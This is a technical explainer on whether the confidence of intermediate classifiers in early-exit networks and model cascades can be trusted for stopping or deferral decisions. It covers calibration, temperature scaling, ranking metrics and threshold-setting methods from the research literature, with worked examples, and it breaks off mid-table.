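# Can the confidence of intermediate neural classifiers be trusted to decide when to stop or defer?

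## How a network stops or defers on its own confidence

A deep neural network passes its input through a stack of layers and normally makes a prediction only after the last one. An early-exit network can make one sooner because it has small classifiers attached to some of the earlier layers. Each of these intermediate classifiers makes a full prediction from what the network has computed up to that point. If a prediction has a high enough confidence score, the network returns it and skips the remaining layers.

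Engineers let networks stop early to save computation. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) observed in *BranchyNet* that features from an early layer are often enough to classify a large share of inputs, so running every layer on every input wastes time and energy. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) divided a fixed amount of computation across a batch of images, using less on the easy ones and more on the hard ones. Both designs were for images, but engineers have since applied the idea to language, and Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) review several dozen variants in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP*.

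Networks that stop early or defer need a way to distinguish easy inputs from hard ones without knowing the right answer, and they usually use the classifier's own confidence. If that confidence is high on a wrong answer, the network stops early with a mistake. Low confidence on right answers removes the savings in computation, because the network continues or defers when it could have stopped.

### One image, three intermediate classifiers

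Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. It has three intermediate classifiers and an ordinary final one, and someone gives it a picture of a cat. (The numbers are made up for illustration.) The first few layers run, and the first intermediate classifier turns their output into three raw scores, one per class, which the literature calls logits. Raw scores can be any size, so the classifier converts them with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

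pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k, and pₖ is the resulting probability. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The network takes the highest one as its confidence and compares it with a threshold, in this case 0.9.

| Classifier | Raw scores (cat, dog, fox) | Softmax probabilities | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.55 | continue |
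| Second | 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.77, 0.17, 0.06 | 0.77 | continue |
| Third | 5.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.96 | exit with "cat" |

The layers after the third classifier never run. With a threshold of 0.75, the picture would have exited at the second classifier with the same answer and less computation. With a threshold of 0.97, it would have reached the final classifier, which has no threshold and answers whatever its confidence. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, write the stopping rule as maxₖ fₖᵐ(x) > τ, where fₖᵐ(x) is the probability that classifier m assigns to class k for input x, and τ is the threshold. Raising τ generally increases both accuracy and computation.

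This procedure does not check whether the answer is correct. Softmax outputs look like probabilities because the formula normalizes them, and any three raw scores would have produced three positive numbers that sum to 1. One has to measure whether answers with a confidence of 0.96 are right 96% of the time.

BranchyNet used a slightly different score, the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Entropy is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and highest when the classes share it evenly, so the network exits when entropy falls *below* a threshold. For the cat, entropy drops from 0.95 at the first classifier to 0.19 at the third. Teerapittayanon and colleagues added two early exits to AlexNet, an eight-layer image network, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. About 66% of the pictures exited at the first classifier, 25% at the second and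 9% at the end. Average time per picture on an ordinary processor fell from 9.56 to 6.32 milliseconds, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.4% to 79.2%. But in ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, 45% of the pictures needed the last layer, and nearly halving the running time lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Both networks are now old, but Kubaty and colleagues still describe a threshold on confidence as the most common strategy.

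Bajpai and Hanawal describe two main ways to train the intermediate classifiers. Joint training minimizes a weighted sum of all the classifiers' losses, so the early layers adapt to serve the early exits as well as the final answer. Separate training fits the network in the usual way, then freezes it and fits only the added classifiers. A classifier trained separately is also called a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input and leaves the network unchanged. With either method, designers usually pick the threshold by trying values on held-out data. The standard exit signal is the highest softmax probability, and "confidence" means that unless otherwise specified. Other signals exist, such as agreement among several consecutive classifiers.

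### Saving computation, calling a larger model, calling a person

The same number can drive three decisions, and they have different stakes.

When an early-exit network continues unnecessarily, it wastes at most a few layers of computation, because each layer builds on the output of the one before. Stopping too early can produce a wrong answer that the later layers would have corrected.

A cascade passes cases between separate models. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice? (2023)* describes a simple version in which trained models run in order, each but the last has a threshold, and the cascade returns the answer of the first model whose highest probability is high enough. Much of the appeal is that no model needs retraining. In a hybrid version, a phone runs the early layers and a server has the full network, so the threshold determines whether a case leaves the phone. All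 these arrangements use low confidence as a proxy for whether deferring would help. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence (2025)* points out that deferring helps only when the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. If a photograph is too blurred for either model, deferring it uses a call to the large model and returns another wrong answer.

Mistakes matter more when the network decides whether to pass a case to a person. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the example of automated diagnosis, where doctors should take over when the network's confidence is low. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warned that a confident wrong prediction bypasses the doctor. A doctor's time costs far more than running a few more layers, so the threshold can't simply be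 set near 1 for safety. The most important measure is the error rate among the cases no doctor reviews.

Raising the threshold can't always bring that error rate as low as needed. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and measured each one's accuracy on the images it kept as the threshold rose. One Vision Transformer (an image network built from the same components as language models) stayed above 95% accuracy whenever it kept fewer than half of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better overall accuracy but never got above 95% at any threshold, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong.

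### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Among all the predictions it makes at confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Guo and colleagues write this as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

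A reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. It groups test predictions by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and has a bar for each group whose height is the group's accuracy. If the classifier is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each group, so readers can't tell whether a large gap involves six images or six thousand.

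Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number and does take the group sizes into account:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ the number in group m, acc(m) the share of them that are right, and conf(m) their average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group has half the predictions, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

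That 0.05 sounds small. But with a threshold of 0.8 the network exits on exactly the first group, where one answer in five is wrong and the confidence implies one in ten. ECE also discards the direction of the error. To recover it, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus average accuracy. In the example this is 0.75 − 0.70, again 0.05. Had 70 of the second group been right, the two gaps would have cancelled to zero overconfidence while ECE rose to 0.1. (ECE has other weaknesses as a guide to exit decisions, including its dependence on how one draws the groups.)

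The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number T before the softmax:

q = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together and lowers confidence, a T below 1 pushes them apart and raises it, and T = 1 changes nothing. Fitting T means choosing the value that makes the true labels in held-out data most probable, which takes a fraction of a second. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

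Changing the temperature T can change exit decisions. With T = 2, the third classifier's scores for the cat picture become 2.5, 0.75 and 0.25, and its confidence falls from 0.96 to 0.78. At a threshold of 0.9, the picture now continues to the final layers, even though the classifier's answer is still "cat".

### Calibration is one thing, sorting is another

When a threshold on confidence decides whether to stop or defer, it matters much more whether right predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones than what the scores are. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a classifier is right at confidences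 0.9 and 0.7 and wrong at 0.8 and 0.6, the right prediction has higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

Calibration and ranking can come apart completely. Imagine two classifiers that each get seven of ten images right.

- Classifier A outputs confidence 0.7 on every image. Its accuracy at 0.7 is 70%, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 lets every image exit, a threshold of 0.8 lets none exit, and no threshold does anything in between.
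- Classifier B outputs 0.95 on the seven it gets right and 0.85 on the three it gets wrong. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29, which is terrible. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps all seven right answers and sends all three mistakes onward.

B is the better of these two for building an early-exit network, but A is better for reporting a probability to a patient, unless B's probabilities are corrected first.

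Real models can come close to classifier A. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction (2026)* examined MedGemma-27b-it, a medical model that takes both images and text, on patches of colorectal tissue, using the confidence that the model states in words. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.553 to 0.106, but the fitted temperature was 200, the largest value the search allowed. The stated confidences were nearly constant before scaling, so a threshold could separate almost none of the predictions, and scaling did not improve this.

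Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two, because then every confidence moves in step. Take one image with raw scores 1, 0 and −10, and another with 1.8, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, so the second ranks higher. At T = 2 they become 0.62 and 0.55, and the order flips, because the second image has two other classes with non-negligible probability and the first has only one. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC as well as ECE across their ImageNet models. The textbook claim that it corrects confidence values without changing their order is therefore a bit too strong for networks with many classes.

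In the same study, larger models in the DLA family of networks had worse ECE but better AUROC, while larger models in the XCiT family had better ECE but worse AUROC. Someone who picks a model for deferral by ECE alone could easily pick the wrong one.

### Are deep classifiers overconfident?

The belief that modern neural networks are overconfident goes back largely to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. Research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. ResNet was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 16.53%. On most of their image and text datasets, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

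Their explanation starts with the training loss, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the true label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident in them, and it then becomes more confident on new images too, without justification. During part of one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the test probabilities got worse. Greater depth, greater width, batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training) and weaker penalties on large weights were all associated with worse calibration, though the group did not claim that they caused it. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%, a better result than several more elaborate methods produced.

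Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend for more accurate networks to be more overconfident, which had been the natural expectation for a few years. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the convolutions of earlier image networks, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated models. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference. The study also examined how much calibration matters when a model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Of two related models, the more accurate one had a lower total penalty than the better-calibrated one as long as it declined no more than 70% of cases. But the two differed by 0.08 in accuracy and only 0.009 in ECE, so the comparison is weak evidence about models whose confidence is seriously wrong.

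Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image architectures, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were systematically underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas earlier networks had been overconfident.

| Network and test data | Measured by | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 4.85% | 2.02% |
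| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The two teams group predictions by confidence differently, so small differences between their rows mean little, but the ConvNeXt difference is large. ConvNeXt was the more accurate of the two networks listed here from Hekler and colleagues (86.2% against 81.8%), yet it had more than twice the calibration error. It erred toward underconfidence, which looks harmless but makes an early-exit network run unnecessary layers and, in a clinic, has doctors review images the model had classified correctly. Why the newer networks tend to be underconfident is an open question, because architecture, pretraining data and training tricks all changed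 together and the study did not separate their effects.

The ImageNet pattern did not hold for medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the architectures to ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retina images, the convolutional ones (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. New networks can still be overconfident. *MUSE (2026)*, a network for sensing with millimeter-wave radio signals, needed a temperature above 1 on all four of its datasets, and temperature scaling cut its ECE by 45% to 70%.

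Language models that state their confidence as a number can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues tested eleven such models from the 2024 and 2025 generations and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. On easy question sets, such as school science, most were underconfident. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, they stated 34% confidence when the true figure was under 10%. A single temperature fitted to all the questions can't correct both errors, because it would have to raise confidence on the easy questions and lower it on the hard ones, where a system most needs to defer.

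## The case for a tuned threshold on raw confidence

Most people who build early-exit networks leave the softmax confidence as it is and tune only the thresholds. They argue that a threshold just splits high scores from low ones. As long as the ranking is good, some threshold will work reasonably well, and it doesn't matter whether it is 0.9, 0.35 or 14.

If g is a strictly increasing function, then c > τ exactly when g(c) > g(τ). Replacing every confidence c with g(c) and the threshold τ with g(τ) would therefore leave the network's exits and answers unchanged, even if ECE rose from zero to a very high value. For the same reason, recalibrating with such a function can't improve the exits of a network whose threshold is already tuned.

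*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers that may decline to answer with an oracle that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of all cases and must accept a share *c* of them, the oracle's accuracy is 100% when c ≤ a and a/c otherwise. A classifier that is 80% accurate and must accept 90% of cases can therefore reach at most 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. Real classifiers fall short of this, and Rabanser and Papernot bound the shortfall by a sum of terms for noisy labels, limited model capacity, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the average chance of being right among the cases the classifier should have accepted, minus the same average among the cases it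 did accept. Calibration has no term of its own, so it can help only by changing one of the others, and a recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores doesn't change the ranking.

The bound is derived for two-class problems. With more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, so the conclusion applies less directly to the networks people mostly use.

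### How BranchyNet and MSDNet set their thresholds

Teerapittayanon and colleagues gave each exit in BranchyNet its own entropy threshold. They tried many combinations, plotted accuracy against running time for each, and picked the knee of the curve, beyond which further speed starts to greatly reduce accuracy. The resulting thresholds look arbitrary: 0.025 for the single early exit in LeNet, 0.0001 and 0.05 for the two in AlexNet, and 0.3 and 0.2 for the two in ResNet-110.

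AlexNet shows that a tuned threshold can be useful even when the confidence values are inaccurate. With natural logarithms, an entropy below 0.0001 implies a confidence above 99.999%, and an entropy below 0.05 implies one above 99%. About 91% of the test pictures exited early under those thresholds, yet the network classified only 79% of all the pictures correctly. Even if it was wrong on every picture that reached the last layer, at least one early exit in eight must have been a mistake, so the intermediate classifiers were badly overconfident. The tuned network was still faster than the original (2.4 times as fast on a graphics processor) and slightly more accurate, though the accuracy gain may come more from joint training, which the team found to reduce overfitting.

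Trying every combination gets expensive as exits multiply. With five exits and 20 candidate values for each, there are 3.2 million combinations. Huang and colleagues reduced the search to one number in MSDNet, their multi-scale image network. They assumed that a fixed share q of the images reaching any classifier will exit there, so the share of all images that exit at classifier k is

qₖ = z(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹q,

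where z makes the shares add up to 1. If reaching classifier k costs Cₖ, the average cost per image is Σ qₖCₖ. They choose q so that this fits the budget, then set each threshold on validation images so that the right share leaves at each exit.

Suppose a network has four classifiers, which take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to reach, and q is 0.5. The shares of images that stop at each classifier are then 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, and an image uses 1.73 units on average. Given 1,000 validation images, the engineer sorts them from most to least confident at the first classifier and sets the threshold just below the confidence of the 533rd. The other 467 continue to the second classifier, where the threshold is set so that the 267 most confident stop. The last classifier labels the images that remain after the third.

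This procedure uses no labels. It uses only the order of the confidences, so it would work equally well if they were rescaled in any way that preserved that order. The network's accuracy then depends on whether the images at the top of each list are the ones the classifier gets right.

On ImageNet, MSDNet reached about 75% accuracy with an average of 1.7 billion operations per image, about 6 points more than a ResNet with the same computation. On CIFAR-100, it matched a 110-layer ResNet with a tenth of the computation. These gains came from MSDNet's design as well as the thresholds. The design gives the early classifiers useful features and lets later layers reuse the earlier work. When Huang and colleagues applied the same exit procedure to a sequence of five separate ResNets, the result was no better than using the individual ResNets without exits.

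The rule is also convenient, but nothing in it shows that a constant q gives the best accuracy for the budget. *Adaptive Deep Neural Network Inference Optimization with EENet* (2023) criticized both BranchyNet's thresholds and later exit rules as heuristics that don't optimize the exit policy. Fixed thresholds are still common. Bajpai and Hanawal found that most language methods choose the threshold that performs best on validation data, usually by accuracy alone, while a few adjust it during use.

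### Which score to threshold

If only the order matters, the choice of score matters a great deal, because different scores can order the same predictions differently. The usual candidates are the highest probability, the entropy, and the margin between the top two probabilities. With two classes they all give the same order. With more classes they may not, as these three made-up predictions over eight classes show:

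| Prediction | Highest probability | Top-two margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 0.60, 0.40, the rest 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Q: 0.65, seven classes at 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| R: 0.51, seven classes at 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 1.65 |

The order from most to least confident is Q, P, R by highest probability. It is Q, R, P by margin, because P's second most likely class also has a high probability. It is P, Q, R by entropy, where lower is better, because P gives little or no probability to six of the eight classes.

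Valade (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, compared the three on six models from the open Pythia family of language models, each with four early exits. Entropy separated right from wrong predictions best in all six, and it tended to do better in the larger models. This is decent evidence for next-word prediction, where the vocabulary is large and the shape of the whole distribution may carry more information, but it provides little evidence about a ten-class image problem.

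Valade also found a case where overconfidence made exit decisions worse. Exit classifiers that started as copies of the model's final output layer became overconfident even on their mistakes, so their entropy was low whether they were right or wrong. Classifiers that started from random weights were more uncertain when they were wrong, which made them better for deciding exits. A tuned threshold can compensate for inflated confidence only if correct predictions still tend to score higher than wrong ones.

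Other scores don't use the probabilities. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) tested the similarity between one layer's internal state and the previous layer's, on the theory that a state that has stopped changing is ready to use for prediction. Similarity takes little computation, whereas a softmax over a large vocabulary takes many operations at every layer. In a later comparison, *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), a softmax-based score did somewhat better, with a speedup of 1.37 against 1.29 for similarity at roughly 31% next-word accuracy. The similarity thresholds in that comparison all lay between 0.986 and 0.995. The model ran 50% faster at the bottom of this range but gained almost no speed at the top, so a usable threshold could not have been guessed from the apparent meaning of the score.

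PABEE, an early-exit method for language models, uses agreement rather than confidence, and stops once several consecutive classifiers predict the same class. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (2022) calls this the patience-based strategy. Temperature scaling can't affect it, because scaling never changes the top-ranked class. But agreement offers only coarse control. With four classifiers, the engineer can require two, three or four matching predictions in a row, whereas a confidence threshold has as many settings as there are distinct scores. The EENet paper also argues that patience needs many exits to separate inputs finely.

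A threshold can also be derived instead of tuned, if one assumes a bound on the classifier's loss. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) does this with the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the classifier gives the true class. If the loss on an input is at most 1, the true class has a probability of at least e⁻¹, or about 0.37. No wrong class can then have more than 0.63, so any answer with a higher confidence must be right. If the loss is below log 2, the true class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right at any confidence. The mathematics is sound, but nobody can check the loss on a new input without its label. The derived threshold therefore relies on an assumption about the loss, whereas ordinary tuning chooses the threshold using held-out data.

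### Ruining the calibration on purpose

If order is all that matters, it should be possible to wreck a network's calibration without hurting its exits. Kubaty and colleagues tried this in an August 2025 version of their paper. They trained MSDNet networks, calibrated each exit with its own temperature, and then distorted the confidences with the function

f(c) = 1/C + (1 − 1/C) × ((c − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C))^α,

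where C is the number of classes. The function maps the lowest possible confidence, 1/C, to itself and 1 to itself, and it bends everything in between. An exponent α of 10 makes the network look very unsure, and an exponent of 0.1 makes it look very sure. With an exponent of 10 the curve is so flat at the low end that a computer may round different scores to the same value, so the team mixed in 5% of the original confidence. For a problem with 100 classes, the formula gives these values:

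| Original confidence | After exponent 10 | After exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

ECE became terrible in both directions, and the curve of accuracy against computation hardly moved.

That result was almost inevitable, because an increasing function doesn't change how images rank by confidence. The team also reset the thresholds for every distorted network, using MSDNet's rule that a fixed share of images leaves at each exit. A different outcome would have pointed to rounding or a bug. The test does show that ECE can't measure how well an early-exit network works, since two networks with identical exits can have almost any ECE. Calibration methods may still be useful in practice, because temperature scaling, unlike this function, can change the ranking.

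The engineer has to refit the threshold after each distortion. If it stays at 0.9 after the exponent-10 distortion, only images with an original confidence above about 0.99 exit, and most of the savings disappear. If it stays at 0.9 after the exponent-0.1 distortion, all images with an original confidence above about 0.45 exit. Moving the threshold to 0.38 in the first case and 0.99 in the second restores the original decisions.

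A single threshold shared by all exits can also work despite this distortion, provided the distortion is the same at every exit, but it fails when the exits differ. Suppose an early exit has the exponent-10 distortion and a later one the exponent-0.1 distortion, and both used to exit at 0.9. They now need thresholds of 0.38 and 0.99. With a shared threshold of 0.38, the later exit releases practically every image that reaches it, while with 0.99, the early exit releases only images whose original confidence was about 0.998 or higher. No value in between reproduces the old behavior. AlexNet's two thresholds in BranchyNet differed by a factor of 500, so this is a realistic concern. To ship a network with one setting, "stop at 90%", 90% does need to mean roughly the same thing at every exit.

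Separate thresholds need enough data at every exit. In the four-classifier example, only 200 of the 1,000 validation images reach the third classifier, so its threshold is the least certain. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many images. Tuning alone also doesn't guarantee a limit on errors on new data; that requires an additional statistical method.

### When a good ranking defers the wrong cases

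A deferring system needs something slightly different from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues worked out what it needs, for a cascade with a small model and a large one, in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*

Let η₁(x) be the chance that the small model is right on input x, and η₂(x) the chance that the large model is. Let c be the cost of calling the large model, measured in errors, so that c = 0.05 means 20 calls are worth one avoided mistake. If the cascade keeps the small model's answer, its expected loss is 1 − η₁(x). If it defers, the expected loss is 1 − η₂(x) + c. Deferring is therefore better exactly when

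η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

The overall loss is an average over inputs, and a decision about one input doesn't affect any other, so following this rule on every input gives the lowest overall loss. A limit such as "defer at most 20% of cases" leads to the same rule, with c set so that the deferral rate reaches the limit.

Even perfect confidence gives only η₁, the probability that the first classifier is correct, and not η₂, the probability that the second is. For example, a sharp photograph of an unusual fox might have η₁ = 0.5 and η₂ = 0.9, while a hopelessly blurred photograph has 0.3 for both. Deferring the sharp photograph raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.4, and deferring the blurred one gains nothing. A cascade that can defer only one of them and chooses by confidence will defer the blurred one, because its η₁ is lower.

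Confidence reproduces the best rule when η₁ and η₁ − η₂ put all inputs in the same order. The simplest case is a large model that is equally reliable on every input, but the condition can also hold when its reliability varies. If η₂ = 0.5 + 0.5η₁, for instance, the large model is also less reliable on the small model's hard cases, but its reliability falls only half as fast, so it still helps most on the inputs with the lowest confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues state the condition for true chances of being right, so it applies to softmax confidence only if that confidence also ranks inputs by η₁.

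In their experiments on ordinary image tasks, confidence was hard to beat. They then built three situations that break the condition.

- **A specialist large model.** The small model, a MobileNet, had learned all thousand ImageNet classes. The larger one, an EfficientNet, had trained on all the dog pictures but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 4% or 2%, confidence kept sending it pictures of things that weren't dogs, which it was worse at than the small model.
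- **Noisy labels.** The team gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Both models then did badly on those classes, and confidence wasted calls on them. The same thing happened on a version of Mini-ImageNet where 60% of the labels were wrong through real-world noise.
- **Distribution shift.** Both models trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 500 images and the others only 50, and the test set had all classes in equal numbers. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, but the small model's confidence didn't identify them well enough.

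As a remedy, the team trained a small network to predict from the small model's output whether deferring would help. This network worked better than confidence in all three situations but added little or nothing on the ordinary tasks. It could also overfit, even with only two small hidden layers. When the specialist had been trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, one version of the network did well on its training data but not on the test set.

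The three situations are artificial to varying degrees, and all the experiments used image classifiers. But checking whether a particular cascade has the problem takes little work. One runs both models on held-out data, groups the cases by the small model's confidence, and counts how often in each group the small model is wrong and the large one right. When Jitkrittum and colleagues did this with the dog specialist, the larger model corrected the small model's answer far less often than low confidence suggested.

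## The case for calibrating each intermediate classifier

The rival view is that engineers should correct bad confidence values first, rather than only tune a threshold to work around them. Overconfident intermediate classifiers stop the network too soon. With a threshold of 0.9, such a network might exit on images that it classifies correctly only 75% of the time, and the later layers, which would have fixed some of those mistakes, never run.

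Calibration links the exit threshold to accuracy. If a calibrated classifier exits whenever its confidence exceeds τ, the accuracy of those exits equals their average confidence, which is above τ. A threshold of 0.9 therefore gives early answers that are right at least 90% of the time, as long as the inputs resemble those used for calibration.

Calibration also lets an engineer calculate a threshold instead of searching for one. Suppose a large model is right 95% of the time on any kind of input (η₂ = 0.95), and one call to it costs as much as 0.05 errors (c = 0.05). Deferring is worthwhile when η₂ − η₁ > c, so the small model should defer whenever its own chance of being right, η₁, is below 0.90. If its confidence equals that chance, the confidence threshold is also 0.90. If the price of a call doubles, the threshold drops to 0.85, and nobody has to collect new labels. Tuning could also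 find both thresholds, but it would require a new search when the price changed.

### A device that decides when to call the cloud

In *Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Pacheco, Couto and Simeone studied an AlexNet split between a mobile device and a cloud server. The device runs the first convolutional layer and one intermediate classifier. When the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, the server runs the remaining layers. To calibrate the classifier, they fitted a temperature on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, then tested the system on 7,000 others.

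Without calibration, the device kept too many pictures instead of sending them to the cloud, and its accuracy on the ones it kept fell short of the threshold. Calibration reduced the number it kept. At every setting, it also brought the device's accuracy above or close to the threshold and raised total accuracy, which includes the pictures sent to the cloud.

Pacheco and colleagues split the test pictures into batches of 512 and called a batch an outage if the device's accuracy was below the threshold. With the threshold at about 0.875, roughly 40% of batches were outages before calibration and none were afterward. These percentages are rough because one pass through 7,000 pictures gives only 13 full batches. A stricter test also failed a batch if it took too long. With a required accuracy of 85%, the uncalibrated system failed at least about 70% of batches even when the deadline was generous,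 while the calibrated one failed as few as about 10%. But with a required accuracy of only 75%, both systems were accurate enough, and the uncalibrated one could do better on tight deadlines because it sent fewer pictures over the network.

Adding a second intermediate classifier on the device made the uncalibrated system worse, because it had two chances to stop when it shouldn't. The calibrated system had fewer outages with two classifiers than with one.

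*Particionamento de redes neurais profundas com saídas antecipadas*, a master's dissertation in Portuguese by Pacheco (2020), gives the clearest figure for how much calibration affects accuracy. It used the same kind of AlexNet with an entropy threshold. Calibrating the first exit raised accuracy by 8% and added 0.023 seconds to the average time per picture when the threshold was 0.8, the connection was slow, and the device took 50 times as long as the server to run a layer. At the loosest threshold, calibration cut ECE about sixfold. *On the impact of deep neural network calibration on adaptive edge offloading*, a later journal article by Pacheco, Couto and Simeone (2023), covered more datasets and networks. It again found that intermediate classifiers were often overconfident and that calibrating them improved the chances of meeting accuracy and latency requirements.

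A weakness of all the comparisons in the 2020 and 2021 work is that they use the same threshold for the calibrated and uncalibrated systems, which someone tuning the threshold would never do. An overconfident device with a threshold of 0.95 may keep nearly the same pictures as a calibrated one with a threshold of 0.85. The dissertation's calibrated network was slower as well as more accurate, which is also what happens when an engineer makes the threshold stricter. So 8% is a fair estimate of how much overconfidence can hurt someone who takes the threshold at face value, but it is weak evidence about whether calibration beats tuning.

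Pacheco, Shifrin and colleagues proposed in *AdaEE* (2023) that the device could also learn its threshold during use. The device has no labels, so it scores each call to the cloud by how much confidence rises at the last layer, minus a penalty for making the call. This method still depends on reliable confidence values.

### A Bayesian correction at every exit

Temperature scaling uses only a classifier's raw scores, so a familiar image and an unfamiliar one with the same scores get the same confidence at any temperature. Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2024), wanted to give the unfamiliar image lower confidence. Their method is based on the fact that training data never determine a network's weights exactly. Somewhat different weights would have fitted the data almost as well, and the predictions they give for an unfamiliar image can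 differ.

The method works in five steps.

1. Train the network and its exits as usual, then freeze them. Each exit ends in a linear layer, which multiplies the image's features by a table of weights to get the raw scores.
2. Estimate how uncertain the weights in that last layer are. The Laplace approximation measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. Where it rises steeply, the data leave little room for other values. Where it is flat, many values would do. The result is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the weights, centered on the trained ones, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.
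3. Turn this into uncertainty about the raw scores of a new image. Their variance is proportional to φᵀVφ, where φ is the image's feature vector and V is a matrix derived from H⁻¹. It tends to be large when the features point in directions that the training data covered poorly.
4. Draw many sets of raw scores from that distribution, apply a temperature and the softmax to each set, and average the resulting probabilities.
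5. Average the result with the predictions of all earlier exits, giving more weight to exits that took more computation to reach.

Each exit has its own temperature and its own prior variance, which sets how much the weights are expected to vary before any data are considered. The team chose both by testing pairs of values on validation images.

Step 4 is what lowers the confidence on strange images. Take the third classifier from the cat example, with raw scores of 5.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and a confidence of 0.96. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only the cat score is uncertain, and use three draws and no temperature:

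| Image | Cat score in three draws | Confidence in each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.96 |
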